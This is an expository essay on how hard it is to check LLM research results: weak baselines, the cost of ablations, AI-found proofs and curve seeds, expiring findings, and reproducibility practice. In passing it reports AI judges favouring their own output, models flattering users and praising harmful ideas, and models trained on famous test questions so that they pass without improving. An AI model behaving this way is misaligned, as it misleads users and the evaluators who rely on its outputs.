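$$\hat{y} = y_A + y_B - y_0$$

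Here $y_0$ is the activity of another gene in untreated cells, and $y_A$ and $y_B$ are its activity after changing only A and only B, all on a logarithmic scale. If $y_0$ is 5, $y_A$ is 7 and $y_B$ is 6, the baseline predicts 8 after changing both. The baseline uses no data on pairs. The deep models trained on 62 pairs, but all seven had larger errors than the baseline on another 62.

None of the seven deep models was better than a baseline that always predicts no change at finding cases where two genes together have a surprising effect. These are the cases where a deep model ought to help, because adding the genes' separate effects can't predict them.

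The deep models also failed to beat simple methods consistently on single genes missing from the training data. The average of all the training results and a linear model each did about as well or better. The papers that introduced the deep models had reported better results, it seems partly because they compared the models with weak baselines. In the paper on a model called scGPT, for instance, the linear model appears to have predicted no change for every gene it hadn't trained on.

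Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues then ran an ablation to separate two possible benefits of pretraining. They gave the linear model the lists of numbers that the deep models had learned to represent each gene. With lists from two foundation models, the linear model beat the plain average but did not consistently beat a linear model that used only the ordinary training data. Lists from another perturbation experiment gave the best results. Pretraining on perturbations therefore helped more than pretraining on a large atlas of cells, which added little.

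The researchers asked the developers of each model to check their code. CPA's developers sent a correction that made the model's results worse, so the researchers kept the original version. The study's main limits are that it used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines.

Miller and colleagues (2025) dispute the conclusion in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, arguing that the scoring was at fault. A useful score should separate a nearly perfect prediction from an uninformative one. They tested 13 scores on 14 datasets and found that several common ones often fail to do this. On the scores that passed, deep models beat the average and linear baselines, and sometimes the additive baseline.

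Suppose a perturbation changes 20 of 1,000 genes by one unit each. A prediction of no change has a total squared error of 20. A model that gets all 20 changes right but is off by 0.2 on each of the other 980 genes has an error of about 39, roughly twice as high. If the score counts only the 20 changed genes, the model's error falls to zero, while the prediction of no change still has an error of 20.

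But Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) point out in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions* that this score, based on the most changed genes, has no negative examples, so a model could predict changes everywhere and lose no points for the false ones. Their slides list an advantage and a drawback for every score they consider. *Diversity by Design* (2025) warns of the opposite danger, that some scores reward a model for predicting the average every time.

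Another study, *Systema* (2025), found that simple averages did about as well as established methods on ten datasets. Treated cells often differ from untreated ones in ways that depend little on which gene the researchers changed. A prediction of this shared difference can score well without capturing the specific effect of changing a particular gene.

Newer work hasn't settled the argument. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on 25 datasets with 24 scores. Scores for overall gene activity were highest when a perturbation had very little effect, while scores for the change in activity were highest when the effect was large. One deep model, PerturbNet, was better than the others at identifying which genes respond, but no method worked consistently on new cell types. In *VCBench* (2026), simple reference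 models were still competitive on perturbations missing from the training data. In *The Delta Gap* (2026), a linear baseline beat every deep variant.

A model's ranking can depend heavily on which methods it is compared with. *OCCAM* (November 2026) reports that a model called Occam came first in 8 of 12 comparisons with other trained models, but in only 5 of 12 once simple baselines were included. In one cell type, all five deep models had errors at least ten times as large as those of a baseline that predicts the average untreated cell. Occam was still the best of all nine methods at telling perturbations apart, so it has probably learned something real that the error score doesn't capture.

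A 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, says that "the jury is still out". Deep models seem to pick up information about individual perturbations, but there is much weaker evidence that this is because they were pretrained on millions of cells.

### What it costs to separate causes

The most informative design measures every combination of old and new parts. The number of combinations doubles with each changed part, so $k$ changes require $2^k$ combinations.

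| Design | Combinations for two changes | Combinations for six changes | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system against new | 2 | 2 | Which change mattered |
| Ablation, one part at a time, plus the old system | 4 | 8 | Which parts interact, once there are more than two |
| Full grid | 4 | 64 | Effects of anything that stayed the same throughout |

For two changes, ablation plus the old system already is the full grid.

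*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that running CORE-Agent once on the 45 tasks of the original CORE-Bench Hard cost about $25 with DeepSeek V3 and $120 with OpenAI's o3. At those prices, with ten runs per combination, a two-by-two grid would cost roughly $1,000 to $4,800, and a full grid for six changes would cost roughly $16,000 to $77,000. If one of the changes is in the training data, the grid costs much more, because every version of the data needs a newly trained model.

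Ten runs is the minimum that Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend for small tests, and it isn't always enough. If single runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and each combination gets $r$ runs, the standard errors are

$$\text{one difference: } \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{r}} \qquad\qquad \text{an interaction: } \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{r}}$$

With $\sigma = 5$ and ten runs, these are 2.2 and 3.2 points. The 8-point interaction in the first example would probably show up, but a 2-point gain would not. A team would need about 100 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gain. Adding questions usually helps more than adding runs. The starting model's scores had a standard deviation of 4.8 points on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, but only 0.3 on the 500 problems of MATH500, although that figure comes from three runs.

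A paper that claims a single cause for a gain doesn't need to test the whole grid of combinations. To show that a training method improves a model, it can test the model with and without that training under the same conditions, as in the DeepScaleR comparison. The result then holds for those conditions. A paper needs a larger design to divide a gain among several changes, or to claim that one of them would also help in other systems.

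The comparisons needed to find out what caused a gain also take people's time. In a small trial by Nadgir and colleagues, five of the study's own authors tried to reproduce results from 20 papers and took about twice as long without an AI agent as with one. Agents could therefore make extra comparisons faster, but the trial had no independent way to check that the results were right.

Finding a strong baseline takes knowledge more than computing power. McGreivy and Hakim note that even researchers with years of experience find it hard to predict which solver will be fastest on a given equation, and they advise machine-learning teams to ask specialists. Sometimes the missing comparison takes almost no computation. The additive baseline for gene pairs needs one addition and one subtraction per gene, whereas Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had to limit the fine-tuning of the deep models to three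 days.

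## Which results outlast the model that produced them

After a provider retires a model, outsiders can no longer run the comparisons that would show why it did well. They can still check some of its outputs, because those checks don't require the model. Claims about the model itself are harder to check, because people can only test them on newer models. When a model only labelled data, a checker can often work without it if someone saved the labels.

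### Seeds that anyone can recompute

In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that secure many of the digital signatures on the web. A fixed procedure scrambles a 20-byte number, called a seed, to set some of each curve's parameters. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from, as Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts, and some people suspected the agency had picked seeds whose curves it could break. The best-known story was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had made the seeds from a joke sentence, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", and then forgotten the wording.

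In 2023, Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, announced a bounty for finding out how the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves were made. An internal version of Anthropic's Claude found the answer in October 2026. According to *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026), the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator, drand48, and not from a joke sentence. Somebody started the generator with the time on the computer's clock, took its output 20 bytes at a time, and rejected any seed that didn't give a valid curve. For P-256, one of the most widely used curves, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the 1,842nd seed tried is the one in the standard.

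Valsorda checked this with a separate program. Six starting times are enough to produce all ten published seeds on Valsorda's list, and anyone can repeat the calculation without Claude.

The match can't be a coincidence. There are about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998. The latest match is the 7,026th seed after its starting time, so someone who tried that many seeds for every second would generate about $4.4 \times 10^{11}$ of them. There are $2^{160}$ possible seeds, and the chance of hitting a particular one by luck is

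$$\frac{4.4 \times 10^{11}}{2^{160}} \approx 3 \times 10^{-37}$$

The same procedure gives 11 other valid seeds that NIST never published, and Valsorda found no good reason for leaving them out. Perhaps a bug in the 1997 software rejected about half of the valid seeds.

The answer also makes a backdoor much less plausible. Cryptographers had described a way to plant a weak curve, but it would have required choosing from about $2^{70}$ seeds. Valsorda calculates that the NSA would have had only about $2^{30}$ options, even if it could have picked any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable seeds after it.

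### A proof that software can check

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, open since the late 2000s, is about polynomials whose variables are each 0 or 1 and whose values stay between 0 and 1. It says that if such a polynomial has degree $d$ and its value varies by more than a negligible amount, then at least one variable has an influence of at least 1 divided by some fixed power of $d$. A variable's influence is how much changing that variable alone tends to change the polynomial's value.

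The probability that a quantum algorithm answers "yes" after reading its input $T$ times is a polynomial of this kind, with degree at most $2T$. An ordinary computer can read the most influential variable, work out which polynomial is left, and repeat until the value hardly varies. If the conjecture is true, the number of reads this takes grows only as a power of $T$, so on most random inputs a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one.

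In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), its research system found the proof using a non-public Anthropic model. The result is that some variable always has an influence of at least roughly $1/d^6$.

PSI released the proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check. The program accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms or earlier steps by fixed rules. The check doesn't depend on whether a person or a model wrote the steps, or on whether the author can explain them.

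Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, had not yet understood the proof when it came out. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) says he believed it anyway because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had already gone through the argument. Four of those experts, who had earlier settled a special case, wrote an exposition for other researchers.

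People still have to check that the Lean file states the right theorem. If the file defined "influence" differently from Aaronson and Ambainis, the program would accept a correct proof of a different theorem. Comparing the definitions takes much less time than reading the proof, and it is worth doing here because AI models wrote both the mathematical statements and the formal proof, according to 凤凰网's *PSI称用Anthropic未公开模型3天证明量子计算重要猜想，成果尚待独立审查* (2026). InternetUA's *ШІ за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026) reports that the physicist Phiala Shanahan examined the Lean version.

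Some AI proofs are too long for anyone to read, so only software can check them completely. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models in November to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Reading that code at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 600 days.

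*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI released results on 372 mathematical problems in October, some with Lean certificates and some without. Hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs by then. Mathematicians could already build safely on the certified theorems, but people still had to read and check the other proofs.

### What outsiders can't check about the discoverer

Checking the seeds or the proof reveals little about how well the AI works. When the model isn't public, most of the evidence about its performance belongs to the company.

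It is unclear how much help the model had. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave Claude the seed problem without mentioning the joke sentence, and that Claude solved it in under 30 minutes. Leaving out the joke story may have helped, because the story was false. Valsorda credits ten people at Anthropic with the solution, and their individual contributions can't be determined from the seeds.

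Aaronson doesn't know what role PSI's research system played compared with the model inside it. Finding out would require running PSI's system with a weaker model and running the Anthropic model in a simpler system. Outsiders have neither the system nor the model, and PSI hasn't said which Anthropic model it used.

Anthropic gave readers more material to check in July 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview found weaknesses in HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and in a reduced version of the AES cipher. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the company released two technical papers and materials for reproducing the results. Anthropic said the model did most of the research itself, while people supplied direction, computing power and extensive verification.

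Anthropic also shared prompts from the work. Willison (2026) quotes some in which a researcher repeatedly tells the model to look for a genuinely new attack and not to change the target. One prompt includes the complaint that models assume the problem is impossible and "need a good amount of prompting". Readers can use the prompts to judge how fair "largely did the research itself" is, rather than having only the company's description.

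Failed attempts are even harder to see. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of solving any given famous problem, and its owner tries it on 40. It will solve two on average, and has a $1 - 0.95^{40} \approx 87\%$ chance of solving at least one. If it solves two and the owner announces only those, it looks the same as a system that tried two problems and solved both. Aaronson was surprised that his conjecture was missing from OpenAI's October release and assumes that OpenAI had tried it. If so, the attempt failed, and a list of solved problems doesn't show it.

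It is also hard to know whether the system would succeed again. Even if PSI made only one run, one success in one attempt is compatible with any success rate from about 5% to 100%. Repeating the run with a newer model wouldn't settle this, because that model may have trained on the published answer. A fair retest needs the original model without web access, and only people Anthropic allows to use that model can run the test.

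### Fifty findings, twenty newer models

A claim about a model's behaviour can't be separated from models in this way, but researchers can still ask whether it holds for the models people use now.

In Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026), the computer scientist Mark Finlayson says that a week after publication someone may release a system that "outperforms your result or invalidates your result". Outperforming a result is different from invalidating it. Turner's *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (2026) describes an April 2026 paper that concluded that doctoral students outperform generative AI on fill-in-the-blank and long-answer questions. All the AI answers came from GPT-4o, so a newer model could outperform the students without invalidating the result for GPT-4o.

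Iacono uses the term "claim currency" for how well the evidence still supports a conclusion after the models have changed. A ranking of the most capable models may be out of date after one new release, but a finding about how much students trust a chatbot may stay informative for much longer because it is partly about students.

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) tested whether 50 widely cited findings about LLMs hold on other models. The findings date from late 2022 to late 2025, according to Губайловский in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. Queen and Zou repeated each test on 20 large and small models, both open-weight and closed, which eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026.

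They compared effects using a relative effect size:

$$e = \frac{\text{effect in newer models}}{\text{effect in the original paper}}$$

An $e$ of 1 means that the effect is as strong as in the paper, and 0 means that it has disappeared. For each finding, the researchers fitted a trend line of $e$ against the models' release dates and read off its value for 30 September 2026. If that value was 0.2 or less, they classified the finding as expired.

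| Verdict | Findings | Share | Typical content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% | Failures of ability, such as miscounting letters or inventing citations |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% | Structural limits and leftover biases, such as trouble with two-step questions |
| Persists | 8 | 16% | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | Preferences, and uneven choices when asked for random numbers |

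The best-known expired finding is about fake references. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited didn't exist. If the finding is simply the share of citations that are fake, it expires when that share falls to 11%. Queen and Zou found that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invent references, though some models still do.

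Models acting as judges still prefer longer answers, but less strongly than before. Their tendency to favour their own output has strengthened, and so has the tendency to praise whatever the user already likes.

"Expired" can also mean that an effect has reversed. An earlier paper found that models preferred abstracts written by AI to those written by people, but in the fitted trend the preference now goes the other way. "Expired" fits poorly here, because models may now have a new bias toward abstracts written by people.

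The original number matters as much as the new one, because $e$ is a ratio. Suppose a paper reported an effect of 50 points when the true effect was 10. If newer models also show 10 points, then $e = 0.2$ and the finding has "expired", even though the true effect is unchanged. Queen and Zou ran reproduction checks alongside their main tests, which can help catch such errors. But some of the original systems, such as the ChatGPT of early 2023, are no longer available, so a check has to rely on a similar model or on the published figures.

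### How long the findings lasted

For each expired finding, Queen and Zou estimated when the trend fell below 0.2. In an invented example, the trend falls steadily from 0.9 for models released in July 2024 to 0.1 for models released in September 2026. It crosses 0.2 in early June 2026, so a finding published in January 2025 would have lasted about 17 months.

Findings lasted about 16 months on average, according to Губайловский. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic about six weeks after a paper described the behavior, but their stereotype of Black women as resilient lasted more than three years.

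That average understates how long the findings last, because it leaves out the 28 that have not yet expired. About 60% of the effects were still visible two years after publication, so the typical finding lasted more than two years by this standard.

Queen and Zou's headline result is that most findings no longer held, or had substantially weaker effects, within 15 months. This majority includes findings that had only weakened; 44% had expired by September 2026. Turner therefore goes too far in saying that most of the claims are no longer true after a few months.

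### What an expired finding says about the original

An expired finding was not necessarily wrong, and it may have been an excellent guide to the models of its day.

The 44% also doesn't apply to research on LLMs in general. Even if the 50 findings were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 58%, and widely cited findings are far from random. People tend to cite striking failures, and striking numbers are more likely than modest ones to be partly due to luck, so they often shrink when someone measures them again, even on the same model. Developers are also most likely to hear about and fix the most cited failures.

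Developers do react to such failures. Губайловский recalls that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days in April 2025 after users complained that it praised even harmful ideas. A developer could also train a model on a famous test question, such as how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry", and the model might then pass that test without getting better at counting letters. Repeating the original questions can't show whether a model has improved or has only learned the answers, but new questions of the same kind can.

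I would expect both to have happened, though the split probably varies a lot between findings.

 Five of the nine reasoning findings have expired, and general progress could explain those as well as targeted training could.

A trend line also hides differences between models. If 17 of the 20 models no longer showed an effect and three showed it at full strength, the average would be 0.15, below the threshold for expiry. Calling the effect "expired" would mislead anyone who uses one of those three models. A finding that persists on average may also have disappeared from the one model that a laboratory uses.

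### Testing an old finding on a successor

*When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (2026) examines an earlier study of whether GPT models can find security flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Because OpenAI had scheduled the three model snapshots used in that study for shutdown in 2026, the paper first repeats the experiment with the same prompt, data and measures, and then tests the findings on other families of models.

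The order matters because a team that skipped the first stage could easily blame the new models for a discrepancy that was there from the start. If the first stage gives different numbers, the cause may be random variation, a changed version or a vague description in the original paper. Once the old snapshots are gone, only the second stage is possible.

The findings under test are patterns rather than exact scores. One pattern is that the models find most of the flaws but raise many false alarms. Suppose a set of contracts has 50 flaws, and a model reports 200, of which 45 are real. It has found 90% of the flaws, but only 22.5% of its reports are correct. Another model would show the same pattern if it found 80% of the flaws and 30% of its reports were correct.

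Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, found something similar for bias by running the same audit three times over 13 months. Models from five providers decided whether to invest in startups, and how much, when the founders differed only in gender, origin and university. The successors of retired models had the same bias as their predecessors, but its size and form differed significantly, so an old audit would have correctly identified the bias but not its size.

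Even a model called under the same identifier a year later had a significantly different pattern of bias, though the difference may be small. If the study's 248,400 requests were spread evenly over five providers and three rounds, each provider received 16,560 per round, enough to detect a change as small as about two percentage points in the gap between two equal groups of founders.

### Labels that a model left behind

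*The Hidden Methodological Layer* (2026), which examines LLM use in software-engineering research, notes that when an LLM only produces labels, differences between models may matter little if researchers have validated the labels against a reliable reference. The risk is greater when later analysis depends on labels that nobody has checked.

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that their labels are correct than it looks, because both can make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each label 90% of texts correctly, choosing between two labels. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 82% of the texts. If they agree on 95% instead, both are wrong on the same 7.5% of the texts. Models trained on similar text could well share mistakes in this way.

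When models disagree about a text, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. People can settle these cases by reading the texts. They also need to read a random sample of the texts on which the models agree, to find mistakes the models share.

What matters most for a paper's conclusion is whether the mistakes fall evenly. Suppose researchers want to know which of two parties runs more negative advertisements. The share that a model labels as negative is

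$$\text{measured share} = p \times h + (1 - p) \times f$$

where $p$ is the true share, $h$ is the share of negative advertisements that the model recognises, and $f$ is the share of other advertisements that it wrongly calls negative. In this invented example, both models have $h = 90\%$. The original model has $f = 10\%$ for both parties, while the new one has 10% for party A and 25% for party B.

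| | Party A | Party B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 40% | 30% | +10 points |
| Original model | 42% | 34% | +8 points |
| New model | 42% | 44.5% | −2.5 points |

The new model's result reverses the original conclusion, which was correct. A checker who saw only the two measured results couldn't tell which to believe, and would be wrong here to trust the newer model's.

A sample of advertisements labelled by people solves this, because it gives estimates of $h$ and $f$ for each party. The checker can then work backwards to the true share:

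$$p = \frac{\text{measured share} - f}{h - f}$$

For party B, the original model's labels give $(34 - 10)/(90 - 10) = 30\%$, and the new model's labels give $(44.5 - 25)/(90 - 25) = 30\%$. Both sets of labels now give the same answer, and the calculation works even if neither model is still available.

The sample has to be fairly large. If people had read only 100 of party B's other advertisements and found that the new model got 25 of them wrong, the uncertainty in $f$ alone would give party B's share a margin of error of about 9 points either way, which is nearly as wide as the gap between the parties.

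Studies that use a model as a judge need the same care, because Queen and Zou found that the strength of judges' preferences has changed. A newer judge may give less credit for length and more to answers from its own model. It may therefore rank two systems differently from the old judge even if their answers haven't changed. People can still compare those answers themselves if someone has kept them.

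## Ways to keep results checkable

Saved answers let people review what an old model wrote, but asking it anything new requires the model itself. The surest way to still have that model in five years is for researchers to use one that anyone can download today.

### Running an open-weight model

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, argue that researchers should justify their choice of a closed or open-weight model as they would any other decision about method. They see three problems with closed models. The provider can change or withdraw the model. Outsiders can't separate the language model from the prompts, filters and tools around it. The provider also withholds information, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible answer.

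Even if the provider never changes anything, it can be hard to separate what the language model does from what the tools around it do. For example, a chatbot may do well at arithmetic because it passes sums to a hidden calculator, and a paper that credits the language model for the arithmetic will be wrong.

How much these problems matter depends on what a paper is trying to establish:

| Aim of the study | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
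|---|---|---|
| Show that something is possible | Yes | Yes |
| Produce solutions that others can verify | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only if its version stays fixed and available | Yes |
| Compare models | Only if outsiders can also separate each model from the system around it | Yes |
| Explain a model's behaviour from its outputs | Only if the provider also releases the withheld information | Yes |
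| Explain it from the model's internal workings | No | Sometimes, but researchers may need the training data or code too |

The table probably overstates how much open weights help explain a model's behaviour from its outputs. Researchers had Qwen2.5's weights but still misread their results because its training data were secret. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) similarly cautions against equating open weights with open science. The table also slightly understates what closed models allow, since some services reveal token probabilities.

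The usual objection to using open models is that some questions are only about the strongest closed ones. A hospital that wants to know whether a particular commercial chatbot gives safe advice can't find out by testing Gemma. Michaelov and colleagues accept studies that evaluate a closed model as a complete commercial product, provided the version stays fixed and the researchers don't claim to know why it behaves as it does.

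Authors can also run an open-weight model alongside the closed one. If the closed model is later retired, a checker can still rerun the open-weight half of the study. If that rerun reproduces the published numbers, the data, the scoring and much of the code must be sound, and any remaining doubt is about the closed model's part. This only works if the authors ran both models before the closed one was retired.

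Many researchers already use both open-weight and closed models. Dong and colleagues found that the share of papers at the main language-technology conferences using open-weight LLMs rose from 23% in 2023 to 88% in 2026, while the share using closed models rose from 33% to 65%. At least 53% of the 2026 papers must therefore have used both ($88 + 65 - 100$), though not necessarily for the same task.

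Running open-weight models requires hardware, but a modest model can be enough for a large study. Dong and colleagues processed their 74,029 papers with a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model in about 90 hours of computing on single graphics chips, or roughly four seconds per paper. They repeated the extraction of model names with a second open-weight model, which agreed with the first 96.7% of the time. The largest models are much harder to run, and their use is still concentrated in relatively few institutions.

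A model that researchers download may not stay available, because the hosting site can remove or replace the file. Michaelov and colleagues advise authors to record where and when they downloaded the model and, if they can, to store a copy.

### Saving what the model wrote

An archive of raw outputs costs much less. It should hold every request and response, including failed requests and runs left out of the paper, with the date, model identifier and settings for each.

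Saving a model's raw answers lets a checker fix scoring mistakes years later. If a scoring program accepts "12" as a correct answer but rejects "12.0", the checker can correct the rule and recalculate the score, which isn't possible with only a file of right-or-wrong marks. The raw answers also let people relabel a sample by hand, compare two runs question by question, or find refusals scored as errors.

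The archive doesn't help with new prompts or questions, and if it holds only one run, it can't show how much the answers vary. It also doesn't prove that the model wrote the text. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Zhaohe Dong, 2026) tested a program that traces reported numbers back to their source files. The program flagged all 49 reports that didn't match their sources, but none of the 25 fabricated reports that did match.

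Logs of requests and answers are usually small enough to store easily. One worked example by Dong and colleagues has 45,000 requests of about 70 tokens each, including the answers, for a total of 3.15 million tokens, or around 13 megabytes of text. Logs from agents that work for hours can be far larger.

The raw records behind *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) remain private until someone redacts them, because the provider attaches details of the researchers' organisation and network to each response. Researchers could avoid this problem with a script that removes those details as each response arrives but keeps the date and model identifier.

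Authors also lose files. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) lists a study of bibliography errors in which the authors report losing their original data, so nobody can reproduce the exact numbers. Depositing the archive in a public repository when the preprint goes up is safer than relying on a laboratory's own disks. Many authors don't keep or share this material at all. Iacono cites a review of 55 papers on LLM pipelines, 61% of which lacked the intermediate outputs.

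### Asking providers to keep old models

Only the provider can keep a closed model runnable. Anthropic promised in 2025 to preserve its models' weights, which prevents the worst loss, deletion, but doesn't give researchers access. The company could later reload a model to settle a serious dispute, but it would also need the serving software, hidden instructions and filters from that time to repeat an old experiment.

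Michaelov and colleagues write that researchers would need to be able to request an exact model version, keep access to it for a reasonable period, and have some assurance that the provider is providing both. As far as they know, no provider offers all three. Dated snapshots from OpenAI and Anthropic meet much of the first condition. OpenAI comes closest to meeting the second, since it may offer dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown, but it doesn't guarantee this. Google kept Gemini 2.5 Pro available for a time, but only to past users, which was of little use to independent checkers.

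Keeping every model running constantly would be expensive. A provider could instead reload its retired models for a few weeks each year and run the requests researchers have queued. Most checks can wait a few months, so this might provide much of the benefit of constant access at a fraction of the cost.

Access can also depend on governments. A US directive suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 soon after its release in June 2026, and Anthropic restored it on 1 July. Dong and colleagues point out that safety filters can block legitimate work in fields such as biology and chemistry, even while the model is available to everyone else.

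### What the checklists ask for

Reporting checklists can get authors to write down what a checker needs, though they can't keep a model available. GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for behavioural science that appeared in 2026, is among the most detailed. Dong and colleagues compared it with the checklists of three conference organisers: ACL in language technology, and NeurIPS and AAAI in AI more broadly.

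| Item | GUIDE-LLM | ACL | NeurIPS | AAAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Date of use | Yes | No | No | No |
| Prompts | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Sampling settings | Yes | Partly | Partly | At least partly |
| Number of runs and spread of results | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Platform and type of access | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Retirement date | No | No | No | No |
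| Plan for after retirement | No | No | No | No |
| Amount of use and cost | Optional | Partly | Partly | No |

Older conference checklists cover repeated runs well, which matter for any machine-learning experiment, but are weak on details that matter only when someone else controls the model. Dong and colleagues propose a list that covers every row of the table. To plan for a model's retirement, researchers can release the raw outputs, name an open-weight substitute and report its results, or state that exact replication will be impossible.

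Letting authors state that nobody will be able to repeat the experiment is useful, even though it may look like a loophole. An honest author can do so in one sentence, and readers then know to run any check soon.

Current reporting is poor. In the papers that Dong and colleagues examined, only 14% of the mentions of closed models give an exact snapshot, and only 7 of the 40 records in Iacono's sample give a comparably precise identifier. Iacono also cites a review that found at least one methodological pitfall in each of 72 papers on security and software engineering, and another that found that 75% of 55 papers lacked controls for randomness.

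These figures don't show that checklists fail. ACL's checklist only partly covers the model version, so many authors who left out the version may have answered every question. A better test would compare papers from the same conference before and after it added the model version to its checklist. Conferences would also have to check the answers.

A longer checklist takes authors more time to complete, and disclosing costs could expose poorer institutions to unfair judgements. Dong and colleagues therefore ask reviewers to treat the items as things to report, not as grounds for rejection. They also recommend numbering each version of the checklist and revising it regularly, as is done with medical guidelines, because a list written for chatbots soon omits details that matter for agents.

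### Updating a claim instead of a paper

Even a complete methods section describes an old model once newer ones are released. Rerunning every study after each release would be impractical, so Iacono proposes updating only the individual claims that are likely to change with newer models.

Authors could first state what kind of claim they are making and describe the tested system in full. When a journal accepts the paper, the authors would add a short note on newer models and which conclusions they might affect. If an important claim is likely to change, they would rerun a small set of cases, chosen in advance, on a newer model. They would publish the outcome as a dated addition, leave the original analysis intact, and say what would prompt the next update. These steps go beyond TRIPOD-LLM, a reporting guideline for medical studies, by covering what happens after data collection ends.

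The cases for the small rerun need to be chosen carefully. Iacono suggests difficult cases and important failures, which are the most likely to change. But if a model missed the fracture in 30 of 200 X-rays, rerunning only those 30 would make almost any model look better, including the original, because some of the misses were due to chance.

The authors could add 30 X-rays drawn at random from the 170 that the old model got right. Say the newer model still misses 6 of the 30 old failures and misses 1 of the 30 old successes. The estimate for all 200 is

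$$6 + \frac{1}{30} \times 170 \approx 12 \text{ misses}$$

which looks much better than 30. But one miss in 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from nearly 0% to 17%, so the total could be anywhere from 6 to about 35. The rerun shows that the newer model fixes most of the old failures, but not that it makes fewer mistakes overall. For that, the authors should spend more of their budget on the old successes.

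Iacono proposes the scheme but says nobody has yet tested whether such small reruns predict the result of a full one. Writing the note at acceptance is still worthwhile, because it takes perhaps an hour and requires no new experiment.

Such reporting can cover only what the provider lets authors see. Iacono's own paper includes a completed statement, but the ChatGPT website didn't show the exact version of the model Iacono used or how the service routed requests.

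### Automated checks before submission

Software can look for problems while the authors still have the model and remember what they did. The checks that need the fewest resources examine the paper and the code without running anything.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ReproRepo*, tested this on 1,149 machine-learning papers. They used 7,553 problems that people had reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code, after trying to use the papers' files. AI agents saw the paper and the code but not the reports, and listed up to ten likely obstacles. On papers from ICLR 2026, the best agent did as follows:

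| Measure | Related problem found | Same problem found |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with at least one reported problem found | 89.7% | 59.7% |
| Papers with every reported problem found | 65.6% | 34.8% |
| All reported problems | 58.1% | 25.4% |

The 90% figure is the most lenient in the table. A "related" finding might identify the right group of missing files but name the wrong file, which could still be enough for an author to fix the fault. GPT-5.5 also judged the matches, and the best agent ran on GPT-5.5. Models tend to rate their own output more highly, so that agent's lead may be slightly overstated.

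The reported false-positive rate of 3.5% is how often the agents still reported a known problem after someone had fixed it in the code. It doesn't measure how many of their other findings were wrong. Li and colleagues examined 89 top-ranked findings that matched no human report and found concrete evidence for all of them, which is encouraging. But every paper in the test had at least one reported problem, so it is unknown how the agents would treat a paper with none.

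The agents were best at finding missing files and mismatched settings. They were worse at finding late crashes and code that finishes but gives the wrong number, which often show up only when someone runs the code. At $1.26 per paper, checking all 5,355 papers accepted by ICLR 2026 would cost about $6,700, less than SAI's estimate for fully rerunning one typical ICML talk paper. The cheap check therefore makes sense as a first pass.

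Fixing the files makes later checks more trustworthy as well. In *ReproBridge* (2026), two people reviewed the outcomes of 409 reproduction tasks from eight papers. They judged 33 outcomes invalid when the tasks used the original code and 6 when the tasks used improved files.

### How far to trust an AI error report

AI checkers have quickly become better at finding errors in the research itself. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured this for public policy studies, using a standard list of error types. About eighteen months earlier, the best models had found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026 they found five in six, and in July one found 99%. The lowest cost of finding half of the errors also fell by a factor of about 90 in a year.

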